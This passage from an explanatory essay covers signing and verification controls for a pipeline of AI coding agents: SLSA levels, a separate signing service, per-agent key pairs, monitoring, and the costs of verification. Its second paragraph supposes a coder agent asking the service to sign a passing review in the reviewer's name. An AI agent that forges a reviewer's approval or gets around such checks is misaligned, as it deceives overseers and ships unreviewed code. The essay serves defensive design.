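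SLSA grades build systems separately from source code. Build level 2 requires an authenticated record from a hosted build service. Level 3 also requires that builds can't influence one another or reach the signing key. The packages had level 2 protection, although several reports described them as level 3. According to SLSA, a level 3 build system would have prevented this route of attack.

So no agent in the shop should be able to read a signing key, including its own. A separate signing service can hold the keys, compute the version's hash, and take the verdict directly from the reviewer's session. Keeping the keys secret is not enough if the service signs whatever an agent sends, so the service also has to verify which stage is calling. Otherwise, the coder could ask it to sign a pass in the reviewer's name.

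The kind of key also matters. *Signed but Not Safe* used one shared secret for signing and checking in its main runs. Anyone who can check such a signature can also forge one, so the shop couldn't safely give the secret to an auditor or to each server. If each agent has its own key pair, the shop can share the public keys freely. When the researchers replayed 832 checks with key pairs, every verdict was the same, but the signatures now identified the signing agent.

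The owner's key needs the most protection, because anyone who holds it can sign a layout that omits the review step. The owner uses it only when the pipeline changes or a layout expires, so she can keep it offline.

Monitoring can reveal key misuse that these precautions fail to prevent. In the TanStack attack, both automated runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure". An alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

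### The cost of verification

In *Signed but Not Safe*, the program's checks took only microseconds, but the signed handoffs used 25% more tokens than structured data, averaged over all conditions, partly because every later prompt contained the manifest. Using a model as the checker raised token use by 51%.

The larger burdens on a review pipeline are probably repeating reviews after small edits, storing the logs, and managing keys and layouts. Nobody has measured these for AI agents, though Koch lists delay, storage and reviewers' time among the things a future test should measure.

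Verification also becomes harder as the number of outside packages grows, since each may have its own chain. SLSA addresses this with a summary attestation, in which one trusted verifier checks all the records for a version and signs a short statement of the result. Everyone else checks only that statement. The shop's merge tool could do this for its servers, which would then reject any code without a valid summary for its exact hash, including files copied to them directly. The servers would no longer need every agent's public key, but they would accept any code the merge tool approved by mistake.
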